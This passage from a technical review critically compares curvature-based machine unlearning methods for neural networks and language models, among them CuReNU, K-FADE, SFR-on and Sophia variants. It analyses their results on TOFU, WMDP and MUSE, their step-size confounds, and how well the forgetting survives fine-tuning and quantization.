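| Original | – | 85.96% | 89.86% |
| Gradient descent | – | 84.69% | 90.12% |
| Newton, pseudo-inverse | 3,709 | 1.44% | 8.86% |
| Newton, γ = 0.001 | 839 | 0.52% | 10.07% |
| CuReNU | 0.36 | 1.37% | 88.65% |
| CuReNUS | 0.38 | 0.14% | 90.88% |

The two standard repairs produced enormous updates, after which the network did about as well as random guessing among ten classes. (The 2024 preprint by Bui and colleagues reports the same four lengths for a different test that removed a random 80% of the images.) CuReNU and CuReNUS came close to the retrained model, as did SCRUB and DELETE, two existing methods that don't use curvature and train the model towards or away from chosen output distributions.

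The comparison between CuReNU and damped Newton is between two damping values, because one damped Newton step with CuReNU's γ would be the same as CuReNU's step. CuReNU took one step here, and damped Newton probably did too, since their running times were almost the same (6,355 and 6,229 seconds). With M = 5 and a length of 0.36, CuReNU's damping is γ = 2.5 × 0.36 = 0.9. It would be 1.8 or 3.6 under the conventions in the preprint and the published pseudocode. Damped Newton used γ = 0.001, the only value the paper reports for it.

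This is good evidence that damping determines whether a Newton step works, but it can't show that cubic regularization beats tuned damping. The practical claim that CuReNU avoids this tuning is only partly fair, because M still has to be set.

### Five rounds on TOFU

For the language-model test, Bui and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices (about 2.1 million weights here). They then removed 80 question-answer pairs in each of five rounds. The table gives ROUGE scores (overlap with the true answers) after the last round. The aim is to match the retrained model's scores.

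| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Real authors | Retain minus forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.390 | 0.573 | 0.731 | 0.183 |
| Original | 0.625 | 0.587 | 0.716 | −0.038 |
| Gradient descent | 0.510 | 0.809 | 0.625 | 0.299 |
| NPO | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| CuReNUS | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.706 | 0.029 |

NPO left the model unusable. This is weak evidence about NPO in general, because the baseline, as described, had no retain loss. In SOUL's runs, models trained with NPO and a retain loss kept most of the knowledge they were meant to retain.

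CuReNUS is closer to the retrained model than gradient descent is in each of the first three columns. It also has the best Tug-of-War score, 0.80, compared with 0.60 for gradient descent and 0.71 for the original model. This score combines the gaps from the retrained model in those three columns and equals 1 for a perfect match.

I would put more weight on the last column, if this were my benchmark, than the paper does.

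The retrained model answers retained questions clearly better than forgotten ones. The CuReNUS model answers both about equally well, because its retained score fell by 0.103 while its forget score fell by 0.170, so much of its forgetting looks like a general decline. Gradient descent lowered the forget score by 0.115 and raised the retained score by 0.222. The Tug-of-War score treats that rise as an error because the retrained model has a lower retained score.

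The retained scores are also relevant to the claim about optimization. Both methods minimize the retain loss, so a better optimizer should do better on the retain set. CuReNUS did much worse there than gradient descent, and worse than the model it started from.

A membership inference attack supports the same conclusion. Bui and colleagues held out 400 TOFU questions from training and tested whether the attack could tell forgotten questions from these similar, unseen ones. Its AUC was 99% on the original model and 64% on the retrained one. After unlearning, it was 98% with CuReNUS and 95% with gradient descent, so the attack could still identify nearly all of the forgotten examples in both cases.

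In a single run that updated all of Llama-2's weights instead of using LoRA, CuReNUS lowered the forget score by 0.131 and the retained score by 0.151. The model before unlearning had the best Tug-of-War score. The paper takes this as a sign that most of the tested methods are not yet good enough for unlearning at this scale.

### Time and memory

| Task | Retraining | Gradient descent | CuReNUS | CuReNU |
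|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 61 s | 9 s | 36 s | 6,355 s |
| AG-News, Llama-2 with LoRA | 4,792 s | 4,642 s | 85 s | – |
| TOFU, Llama-2 with LoRA | 901 s | 181 s | 340 s | – |

CuReNU took about a hundred times as long as retraining the network, which it was meant to avoid. CuReNUS was faster than retraining on every task, and more than fifty times faster on AG-News. It is fast because it uses very little data. Its ten outer steps, with batches of 10 and 5, draw 150 examples in total, while gradient descent went through the full retain set.

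CuReNUS's peak memory on TOFU was 131 GB, compared with 98 GB for retraining. In theory it needs to store only two vectors the size of the model, a gradient and a Hessian-vector product, but differentiating twice also requires keeping more intermediate results.

### Where the gain over gradient descent comes from

Gradient descent on the retain loss is the closest control, because it uses the same objective without the Hessian. In their preprint, Bui and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to second-order information, and in the published version they attribute it to stronger convergence guarantees. But the runs also differed in step length, batch size and number of steps.

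The gradient-descent baseline was not tuned either. Most of the other baselines had their learning rates chosen by search, while gradient descent kept the rate from training. In a separate FashionMNIST experiment, Bui and colleagues varied that rate and found that accuracy on the forget set changed a great deal. They rightly present this as a weakness of gradient descent, but it also means that step size alone can change how much a model forgets under this loss.

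With γ = 0.9, CuReNU's step in flat directions matches gradient descent with a learning rate of about 1.1, over a hundred times the baseline's 0.01. Plain gradient descent could not safely use that rate, because it would diverge along any direction with curvature above about 1.8. CuReNU uses the Hessian to shorten the step along those few sharp directions, which makes the long step possible everywhere else, as Sophia's curvature estimate did in the two-weight toy loss. Curvature is therefore useful here, though mainly because it permits longer steps.

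CuReNUS's result on FashionMNIST is harder to explain. It took 100 inner steps in total, at the same learning rate as the gradient descent baseline. The baseline ran for five epochs, or about 4,200 steps if it kept the training batch size of 64, and barely affected the removed class. It is hard to see how 100 similar steps on the same loss could erase that class.

The shortcut for large gradients is one possible explanation. With M = 5, a gradient of length 0.3 with little curvature along it gives a step of length 0.35, which again corresponds to a learning rate above 1 and is close to the reported update length of 0.38. Another possible explanation is the negated forget-set gradient from the appendix. The Hessian doesn't play a large role in either explanation, and the published details aren't enough to tell which is right.

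### Two other Newton-like methods

Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*, had already tried repeated Newton-like steps on language models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Their Fisher Removal climbs the forget-set gradient and divides by curvature from the retain set:

θ ← θ + s·F⁻¹∇ℓ_forget,

where s is a hand-set unlearning rate. F is an empirical Fisher matrix built from up to 1,024 retain-set gradients. To save memory, it keeps only blocks 48 weights wide along the diagonal. The calculation starts from a multiple of the identity matrix, which acts as damping, so the method has two settings that control step length.

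Gu and colleagues found that Fisher Removal updates the weights aggressively and that the model can deteriorate noticeably after a few rounds. Their alternative, Fisher Forgetting, adds random noise to the weights, with more noise where the retain set's curvature is low. Its update, as printed, contains no forget-set gradient, so the forget data affect it only through the number of batches. The Gauss-Newton methods in the next section keep the basic form of Fisher Removal but use a better curvature estimate.

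Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, avoid inverting the Hessian altogether. They imagine two training runs with the same starting weights and the same batches, one of which leaves out a single example. Let v be the gap between the two sets of weights. At each training step with learning rate η, the gap changes approximately as

v ← (I − ηH)v,

and whenever the batch contains the omitted example, v also gains η/B times that example's gradient, where B is the batch size. At the end of training, adding v to the weights approximates a model that never saw the example. To delete several examples, one adds their vectors together.

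The method multiplies the gap by I − ηH, which is about 1 in directions where the curvature is near zero, whereas Newton's method would divide by a number near zero. Flat directions therefore don't produce very large values, and the method needs neither damping nor a convex loss.

The method stores a vector for every training example, with one number per trained weight. For TOFU's 4,000 examples at four bytes per number, the vectors take up 34 GB with the LoRA weights above and about 108 terabytes for all of Llama-2-7B. Each vector also has to be updated through the rest of the training run. Qiao and colleagues report that deletion itself takes milliseconds, but when Bui and colleagues evaluated the method on FashionMNIST, they put the preparation at 468 hours, for a network that retrains in about a minute.

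## Gauss-Newton steps that use the curvature of retained data

K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure), developed by McKinney and colleagues, has the same basic form as Fisher Removal but uses a richer curvature estimate, K-FAC. It also sets the length of each step separately from its direction, which makes the contribution of curvature easier to see than in Sophia or CuReNUS.

### The least disruptive way to forget

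Let g be the gradient of the forget-set loss, so a small change δ in the weights raises that loss by about gᵀδ. McKinney and colleagues measure the damage outside the forget set with the KL divergence between the original model and the changed one, averaged over the retain set. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same output probabilities and grows as they differ.

With no change to the weights, the KL divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope there is zero too. The first term that matters is quadratic:

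KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ,

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix of the retain set. In general, G leaves out part of the Hessian. Here it leaves out nothing, as Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, derive, because the missing part depends on the gap between the two models' outputs, and at the starting point there is no gap.

The task is now to find the δ that raises the forget loss by a chosen amount c with the smallest disturbance:

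minimize ½ δᵀGδ subject to gᵀδ = c.

With a Lagrange multiplier μ, the minimum satisfies Gδ = μg, so δ = μG⁻¹g. Choosing μ to meet the constraint gives

δ = c G⁻¹g / (gᵀG⁻¹g).

The best step has the direction G⁻¹g, where g is the forget gradient and G is the curvature of the retained data. The amount of forgetting, c, affects only the step's length. The disturbance is c²/(2gᵀG⁻¹g), so forgetting twice as much causes four times the disturbance.

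The influence update has the same form, but its theory fixes the step length, whereas K-FADE's step length has to be tuned. Damping G, as K-FADE does, is equivalent to adding a penalty of ½γ‖δ‖² to the disturbance, which discourages long steps even in directions that seem to have little effect on the retained outputs.

### An example with two weights

Suppose one output of a layer is the sum of two inputs, weighted by w₁ and w₂. The two inputs usually rise and fall together on retained text, but only the first is active on the forget text. Let G have 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off the diagonal, and let the forget gradient be (1, 0). The table shows the step each method needs to raise the forget loss by 1.

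| Preconditioner | Change in (w₁, w₂) | Disturbance of retained outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient ascent) | (1, 0) | 0.500 |
| Diagonal of G | (1, 0) | 0.500 |
| G with damping 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.430 |
| G with damping 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.196 |
| G without damping | (1, −0.90) | 0.095 |

Raising w₁ alone changes the output on retained text. Lowering w₂ at the same time cancels most of that change and reduces the damage by a factor of five. It does not reduce forgetting, because the second input is inactive on the forget text.

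Changing the learning rate only changes the length of (1, 0), not its direction. Adam and Sophia rescale each weight's update separately, which doesn't help either, because the gradient for w₂ is zero and neither would move it on the first step. The Gauss-Newton step is longer than the gradient ascent step (1.35 versus 1), so its length doesn't explain why it does less damage.

A diagonal estimate is useful when the weights differ in curvature and don't interact. With curvatures of 100 and 1 and a forget gradient of (1, 1), dividing by the diagonal cuts the disturbance from 12.6 to 0.5. The diagonal estimate fails in the table because all the useful information is off the diagonal.

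### Kronecker-factored curvature

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, estimates those off-diagonal entries cheaply. Take a layer with two inputs a₁, a₂ and two outputs, and let w_ij be the weight from input j to output i. If e_i is the derivative of the log-probability of a sampled answer with respect to output i, then the gradient for w_ij is e_i a_j. The Gauss-Newton entry for the pair w_ij and w_kl is therefore

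E[e_i e_k a_j a_l].

Four weights give 16 such entries. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output derivatives vary independently, which splits each entry into a product:

E[e_i e_k a_j a_l] ≈ E[e_i e_k] · E[a_j a_l] = S_ik A_jl.

Two 2 × 2 matrices, A and S, now replace the 4 × 4 one. A records which inputs are active together, and S records which outputs affect the model's predictions together. If A has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, and S₁₁ is 1, then the curvature for w₁₁ and w₁₂ equals the G from the two-weight example.

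The saving grows with the size of the layer. In the example from *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016), layers with 1,000 units give blocks of 10⁶ × 10⁶, or a trillion entries, while the two factors have a million entries each. Inverting the factors is enough to invert the block, so the undamped step is S⁻¹VA⁻¹, where V is the layer's forget gradient arranged as a matrix like the weights.

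K-FAC also treats different layers as independent, so it can't use a change in one layer to cancel the effect of a change in another. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), which introduced the method, calls the independence assumption within a layer a major approximation that probably never becomes exact under realistic conditions, but reports that it is fairly accurate in practice.

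A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each one with another pass over the data. It stores one extra number per weight.

### How K-FADE sets its steps

To take K steps, K-FADE splits the forget set into K equal parts and does the following for each part:

1. Estimate G on the retain set at the current weights.
2. Compute the forget gradient g on this part of the forget set.
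3. Compute r = (G + γI)⁻¹g.
4. Move the weights: θ ← θ + αr/√(gᵀr).

Dividing by √(gᵀr) limits the predicted effect of every step on the retain set to a KL divergence of ½α². It also means that multiplying the forget loss by ten doesn't change the step. Changing γ mainly affects how closely the step follows the direction of the plain gradient, while α sets how much the step may disturb the model's behavior on the retain set. McKinney and colleagues found that this normalization kept several steps stable at a fixed α, so they didn't have to tune each one.

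K-FADE takes one step on TOFU, with damping γ = 10⁻⁸ and values of α between 0.0025 and 0.011. On WMDP it takes four steps for biology with α = 0.002, then four for cybersecurity with α = 0.005, all with γ = 10⁻¹⁴. It changes only feed-forward weights, in all layers for TOFU and in layers 3 to 6 for WMDP.

The forget loss on TOFU is the ordinary prediction loss. For WMDP, McKinney and colleagues use a margin loss, which equals log((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p, so tokens the model already predicts badly dominate the average. With the margin loss, the size is always 1. McKinney and colleagues found the margin loss more effective for suppressing knowledge, particularly over many steps.

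### One step on TOFU

These are the results for LLaMA2-7B after forgetting 10% of the authors. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, forget set | ROUGE, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GradDiff | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
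| SOUL with GradDiff | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

K-FADE is the only method here that the test does not distinguish from retraining. Gradient ascent forgot too little, while SOUL forgot far too much, and its model answered forget-set questions with strings of Cyrillic and other non-English characters. K-FADE damages the model more than its model utility score reflects, since its answers about retained authors share only about half their wording with the correct answers.

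On the easier task of forgetting 5%, K-FADE had a forget quality of 0.87 and SimNPO had 0.63. Both are well above 0.05, so the gap means little, but K-FADE had higher utility (0.57 against 0.51).

McKinney and colleagues swept K-FADE's step size but ran SimNPO and SOUL with their published default settings. For each method, the table shows the model with the largest product of forget quality and utility, which favors methods that were tried with more settings. SOUL's defaults also come from a paper that defined forget quality differently and rewarded very low forget accuracy. Better tuning might close some of the gap between SimNPO and K-FADE, but that gap is large on the 10% task.

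K-FADE's sample answers are mixed. When asked to name a geology author from Karachi, its model fluently gave a wrong name, much as the retrained model did. When asked which genre the correct author wrote in, K-FADE's model began repeating "Hina". McKinney and colleagues judge SimNPO the most fluent of the methods on forget-set questions.

### Eight steps on WMDP

In experiments on unlearning hazardous knowledge, McKinney and colleagues compared K-FADE with RMU and ELM on Zephyr-7B. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget texts, and ELM steers the model towards harmless answers. The retain set came mainly from Wikipedia. To test for side effects, they measured the KL divergence from the original model on 30,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, none of which K-FADE had used to estimate curvature.

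| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Writing score out of 10 | KL per token on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the last column compares them at nearly equal forgetting. K-FADE changed ordinary answers about 45% less than RMU did. K-FADE is designed to keep this change small, and the benefit extended from Wikipedia text to a different kind of data.

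The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the curvature. RMU and ELM use different losses from K-FADE, and McKinney and colleagues took the finished RMU and ELM models from the original developers without tuning either one for low KL divergence. They chose the layers, step sizes and retain data for K-FADE separately.

K-FADE's remaining damage falls heavily on harmless topics near the forget set. For example, when asked how a virus enters a host cell, the model produced a string of brackets and the word "Ant". The unlearning is also shallow, since 200 steps of fine-tuning on related biology papers restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, as it did for RMU and ELM. Someone who still controls the weights can add the original K-FADE update again, which restored more of the forgetting than doing the same with RMU or ELM.

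### Exchanging the curvature matrix

McKinney and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of curvature from that of step size. They took a single step on the 10% TOFU task with Phi-1.5, a smaller model, and changed only the matrix that preconditions the forget gradient. They compared K-FAC, EK-FAC, the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the identity matrix, which gives plain gradient ascent. For each, they swept the step size and plotted forget quality against the KL divergence on retained data.

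K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both did much better than the diagonal approximation. A diagonal step long enough to reach a high forget quality also significantly damaged model utility and retained outputs.

Step size can't easily explain this result. Every run started from the same weights with the same forget gradient, and the sweep tried a range of step lengths for each matrix. At equal disturbance, the steps differed only in direction. The diagonal in this test was also a better curvature estimate than SOUL's, because it used only the retain set, while SOUL's also includes the forget loss.

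My main doubt about the diagonal's poor result concerns damping. The diagonal and EK-FAC runs used γ = 10⁻¹⁰, and K-FAC used 10⁻⁸. McKinney and colleagues report that EK-FAC is less sensitive to this choice than K-FAC, but they show no damping sweep for the diagonal. With so little damping, a noisy diagonal estimate can produce very large updates, so a larger γ might have helped. Taking only one step also puts a rough estimate at a disadvantage, because no later steps can correct its errors.

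In a related test, fitting EK-FAC on the forget and retain sets together generally made the side effects worse. The derivation predicts this, because curvature from the forget set discourages the changes that forgetting requires.

Xiao and colleagues separate direction from step size in another way. They apply K-FAC to the retained data once, before unlearning, and find the directions that account for most of the curvature in each factor. Training can then change the weights only in the remaining directions. An ordinary optimizer such as Adam chooses the movement within that space, including the length of the steps.

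Their controls replace the low-curvature directions with the same number of random or high-curvature ones. They ran all three versions at several learning rates on the 10% TOFU task, with SimNPO as the loss and a three-billion-parameter Llama model. As the learning rate rose, the low-curvature version forgot more and kept its utility. The other two lost utility at the highest rate and still forgot less than the low-curvature version, so raising the learning rate did not make up for the wrong directions. Because all three versions used the same number of directions, the size of the restriction alone cannot explain the difference.

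The gains in *CurvDelta* vary by benchmark. On the same TOFU task with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, utility was 63.2 with the restriction and 38.9 with unrestricted fine-tuning, compared with 64.6 for retraining. The p-values for forget quality were about 0.08 with the restriction and 0.04 without it. On the MUSE books task, the restriction raised the retained-knowledge score from 46.8 to 55.8. OPLoRA, a low-rank method that does not use curvature, reached 58.2 but left more of the books' text in the model.

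### The cost of estimating curvature

For Phi-1.5 on TOFU, a full EK-FAC estimate took about as long as retraining the model on the fine-tuning data. Using K-FAC or fitting EK-FAC on fewer examples was faster, with little loss of quality. McKinney and colleagues estimate that SimNPO's ten epochs on the 10% task would take about as long as EK-FAC with 900 examples and slightly longer than K-FAC.

Most of this computation happens before the unlearning step. Someone who stores the curvature estimate and the forget gradients can try new values of α and γ with almost no extra computation, and can reuse the curvature estimate for later requests. First-order methods need a new training run for each setting, so the same amount of tuning takes much more computation.

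Storing the K-FAC factors takes a substantial but manageable amount of memory. A feed-forward matrix in LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 × 11,008 weights, and its two factors have about 138 million entries, three times as many as the matrix. McKinney and colleagues fitted EK-FAC to models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on eight H100 processors, and the fitting time grew roughly in line with model size.

### What a local step leaves behind

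The derivation holds only for small changes. At α = 0.011, the largest value on TOFU, K-FADE's formula predicts a KL divergence of at most 0.00006 on the retain set. A change that small would hardly affect the answers, yet retained ROUGE on the 10% task was only 0.52. The step probably went well beyond the region where the quadratic model is accurate, unless the software scales the curvature differently from the formula. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that their K-FAC estimate of the disturbance was much smaller than the measured one, although the two rose and fell together.

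If the quadratic model fails at this distance, G⁻¹g may no longer be the least damaging way to forget. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures how much avoidable damage such a step can leave. Its method first edits the weights along forget gradients, preconditioned by K-FAC curvature from unrelated text. It then fine-tunes the model to bring its outputs on unrelated text back towards the original model's, rejecting any update that would undo the forgetting.

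| Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 68.37% |
| Both stages | 28.99% | 63.80% |
| Curvature-guided edits only | 29.23% | 57.92% |
| Fine-tuning stage only | 34.31% | 60.26% |

The second stage recovered more than half of the lost MMLU accuracy without weakening the forgetting. So the curvature-guided edits had changed the weights in some ways that hurt accuracy and were not needed for forgetting. The edits were still useful, since fine-tuning alone did worse on both measures, but this comparison removes the whole editing stage, so it does not isolate the effect of curvature.

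Chen and colleagues also varied the damping. With more damping, the model generally preserved its MMLU performance better but forgot less. A shorter step would have the same effect, and they did not hold forgetting fixed across these runs, so we can't tell from the results whether the change in the step's direction mattered.

### Remain geometry without a curvature matrix

In 2024, before K-FADE, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, had arrived at a similar formula. They look for the step that brings the model's outputs closest to those of the retrained model, and measure the size of a step by how much it changes outputs on the remaining data. Their result is

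θ ← θ + α̃ H_r⁻¹ H_f* (H_r*)⁻¹ ∇L_f,

where H_r and H_f are the Hessians on the remaining and forget data, L_f is a forget loss with a weight on each example, and a star marks quantities measured at the retrained model. H_r⁻¹ plays the same part as G⁻¹ in K-FADE. The two starred matrices estimate which weight changes would bring the forget-set outputs closer to the retrained model's.

The algorithm they run, SFR-on, does not compute any of these inverses. It replaces the starred matrices with a mask that compares the squared gradients of the two datasets and lets the forgetting step change only weights that matter relatively more to the forget set. For H_r⁻¹, it repeats three steps:

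1. Take one ascent step on the forget loss.
2. Take a few ordinary descent steps on the remaining data.
3. Move from the old weights towards the result by a fraction α.

In the image experiments, α is 1, so the third step moves the full distance. The method therefore alternates one forgetting step with one to five retaining steps.

The alternation does respond to curvature. If the weights start at a minimum of the retain loss and the forgetting step moves them by δ, the retain gradient becomes H_rδ. One retaining step with learning rate η then leaves

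(I − ηH_r)δ.

In the two-weight example, gradient ascent gives δ = (1, 0), where the retain gradient is (1, 0.9). A retaining step with η = 0.5 then moves the weights to (0.5, −0.45), which lies exactly in the Gauss-Newton direction. The exact match is specific to these numbers, but in general, once the model has moved, the gradient of the retain loss contains curvature information that any optimizer can use. A first-order method such as GradDiff also uses this information, but it comes from small batches and only after some damage has occurred.

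(I − ηH_r) is not the inverse of H_r, because it leaves moves in flat directions unchanged, whereas the inverse would lengthen them. The paper's proof that SFR-on approximates the inverse is weak here. It replaces the square of the forget gradient with the gradient itself, on the grounds that the difference is negligible when the step is small, but the term being estimated is then equally small. If the retain loss were exactly quadratic with positive curvature everywhere, running the second step until the retain loss reached its minimum would completely undo the forgetting.

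Huang and colleagues tested SFR-on mainly on image models. Their ablation starts with joint training on both losses and adds one component at a time. The table gives the average gap from the retrained model, in percentage points, across three accuracy measures and a membership inference attack.

| Version | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3.20 | 6.62 |
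| Alternating steps | 2.00 | 5.83 |
| With example weights | 1.47 | 4.67 |
| With the mask as well | 1.20 | 3.85 |

The first change is the one Huang and colleagues attribute to curvature. It improved the average gap on both datasets, but the KL divergence from the retrained model fell only on CIFAR-10, from 0.32 to 0.23, and stayed at 0.73 on TinyImageNet. The alternating version also uses separate learning rates for forgetting and retaining (0.25 and 0.01 on CIFAR-10) and takes five retaining steps for each forgetting step. Huang and colleagues do not list the rates for joint training or match how far the two versions moved, so their ablation does not isolate the effect of curvature.

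They also ran two language-model tests, both on Phi-1.5 with TOFU. With 5% of the authors as the forget set, SFR-on reached a forget quality of 0.63 and a utility of 0.43 in 3.3 minutes, while a combination of NPO and GradDiff reached 0.55 and 0.41 in 5.7 minutes. Both forget-quality scores are far above 0.05, so they do little to separate the methods. The test with a single author as the forget set separates them even less, because every method scored about 0.95 or higher. Neither test includes a version of SFR-on without the retaining steps or the mask.

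## Sophia after SOUL: a SemEval entry and a comparison with sign-based optimizers

Two 2025 projects used Sophia for unlearning without improving its curvature estimate. One was a competition entry, and the other tested how well forgetting survives later changes to the weights. Neither repeated SOUL's comparison with matched settings, but a larger study from November 2026 came closer.

### The Lacuna Inc. entry

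SemEval is an annual set of language-processing competitions, and its fourth task in 2025 was unlearning. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, to memorize invented stories, invented biographies containing personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Teams submitted code, which the organizers ran on private forget and retain sets.

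The final score was the average of three numbers:

- the harmonic mean of twelve forgetting and retention scores
- accuracy on MMLU
- a privacy score of 1 − 2|AUC − 0.5|, based on a membership inference attack.

To stay on the main leaderboard, a seven-billion-parameter model had to keep an MMLU accuracy of at least 0.371, three quarters of its original 0.494.

Kudelya and Shirnin (2025), in *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained only low-rank adapters, the small added matrices that Bui and colleagues also used. Their first phase resembles an influence update:

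θ ← θ − η g_f / (F + γ).

Here g_f is the average forget-set gradient, F is the average squared gradient on the retain set, and γ is the damping. Weights that matter to the retain set should therefore move less. If g_f is the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss, the minus sign as printed would train the model to predict the forget set, so the code presumably negates the loss first.

The second phase runs Sophia on batches from the forget set. It also uses squared gradients as its curvature estimate and refreshes the estimate with a probability of 6% to 10% at each step. The published description includes no retain loss in this phase.

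### Three settings with very different step lengths

The damping in the first phase is large compared with most squared gradients. With γ = 0.001 and a gradient norm of 1, at most 1,000 weights can have a squared gradient above γ. For the other weights, the update is close to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η/γ.

In the second phase, Sophia multiplies the squared gradient by 1.1 to 1.2, compared with 0.04 in SOUL, and its minimum denominator is 10⁻⁸. Kudelya and Shirnin do not give the clipping limit. With Sophia's usual limit of 1, a weight with a roughly constant gradient moves by the full η unless the gradient's magnitude exceeds about 0.8. Few weights can have gradients that large, so this phase probably consisted almost entirely of sign steps.

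Both phases therefore depend heavily on settings that control step length, and those settings differed widely between the three setups Kudelya and Shirnin tested. The table gives two measures of step length, calculated from the published values. The second measure assumes that all listed epochs belong to the Sophia phase and that every weight takes full sign steps.

| | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 |
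|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Damping γ | 0.00005 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| First-phase rate for most weights, η/γ | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Longest possible path in the Sophia phase, relative to setup 3 | 6 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Forgetting and retention | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Privacy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 0.354 | 0.482 | 0.483 |
| Final score | 0.157 | 0.221 | 0.254 |

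Setup 1 could move the weights much further than the others and was the only one to fall below the MMLU threshold. A privacy score of 0.0 means the attack's AUC was close to 0 or 1, so an attacker could separate forgotten biographies from unseen ones almost perfectly in all three cases.

MMLU contributes 0.161 of the best final score of 0.254. A model that had not unlearned anything would get about 0.165 from MMLU alone, which is more than Setup 1 scored.

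Lacuna Inc. is ninth of the 11 teams in the organizers' table, which is sorted by performance on the larger model. The winner, AILS-NTUA, scored 0.706 using GradDiff and low-rank adapters, training on small chunks of the forget set mixed with a larger amount of retained data. SemEval's *Unlearning sensitive content from Large Language Models* lists baseline scores of 0.243 for GradDiff and 0.188 for NPO, but the organizers ran every baseline at the same learning rate without tuning.

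Kudelya and Shirnin left ablations to future work. They mention preliminary results in which the two phases worked better together, but give no numbers. The entry has no version that uses only the first phase and none that replaces Sophia with AdamW, so it cannot show whether Sophia helped.

### Optimizers that use less information

*Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes from the same group as SOUL and shares several of its authors. It examines whether the choice of optimizer affects how well forgetting survives changes to the weights. It ranks optimizers by "grade", the amount of information each one uses about the loss. Sophia has the highest grade, followed by Adam and then several simpler methods.

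8-bit Adam stores numbers in 8 bits (256 possible values) instead of the usual 16 or 32. Lang and colleagues describe this as compressing the step, although the 8-bit optimizer they cite compresses Adam's running averages.

SignSGD and signAdam keep only one bit per weight:

signSGD: θ ← θ − η·sign(g)

signAdam: θ ← θ − η·sign(m),

where m is the momentum. SignAdam, as written here, is what Sophia becomes when every weight's update hits the clipping limit. Comparing it with Adam therefore shows what happens when an optimizer keeps Sophia's sign steps and drops the curvature estimate.

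Zeroth-order optimization doesn't compute a gradient. It picks a random direction u, measures the loss a short distance μ to either side of the current weights, and uses the difference as a slope:

ĝ = u · [L(θ + μu) − L(θ − μu)] / 2μ.

Averaging over several directions reduces the noise. The result estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, in which each point takes the average value of its surroundings. If u has length 1, a quadratic approximation of this smoothed loss is

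L(θ) + ½μ² × (average curvature over all directions).

Zeroth-order optimization therefore responds slightly to curvature even though it never estimates the Hessian. The effect is probably small in a language model, because the loss is nearly flat in most directions.

### Forgetting before and after quantization

Lang and colleagues ran NPO on both parts of MUSE with Sophia, Adam, 8-bit Adam and signAdam. They then quantized the unlearned models' weights to 4 bits, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs. Quantization can bring back forgotten text because it rounds each weight to one of 16 values, so a weight that unlearning moved only slightly may round to the same value as before.

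Before quantization, all four optimizers produced a similar degree of forgetting. Quantization reversed the most forgetting with Sophia on both benchmarks, and it reversed less with signAdam than with Adam. Lang and colleagues give exact scores for Adam, signAdam and several other methods, but only plot the results for Sophia and 8-bit Adam. In the table, verbatim recall measures how closely the model reproduces the forget-set text, and the last column measures its knowledge of retained material.

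| NPO on MUSE | Verbatim recall | After 4-bit quantization | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Books, Adam | 0 | 48.5 | 53.7 |
| Books, signAdam | 0 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Books, signSGD | 0 | 15.6 | 44.5 |
| Books, zeroth-order | 20.7 | 16.2 | 36.6 |
| News, before unlearning | 58.4 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| News, Adam | 0.9 | 34.0 | 43.4 |
| News, signAdam | 0.7 | 14.4 | 42.3 |
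| News, signSGD | 2.7 | 29.4 | 37.4 |
| News, zeroth-order | 21.3 | 17.3 | 41.2 |

On the news task, quantization reversed nearly all of the verbatim forgetting from Adam. After quantization, the Adam-unlearned model scored 34.0, almost the same as the quantized original model.

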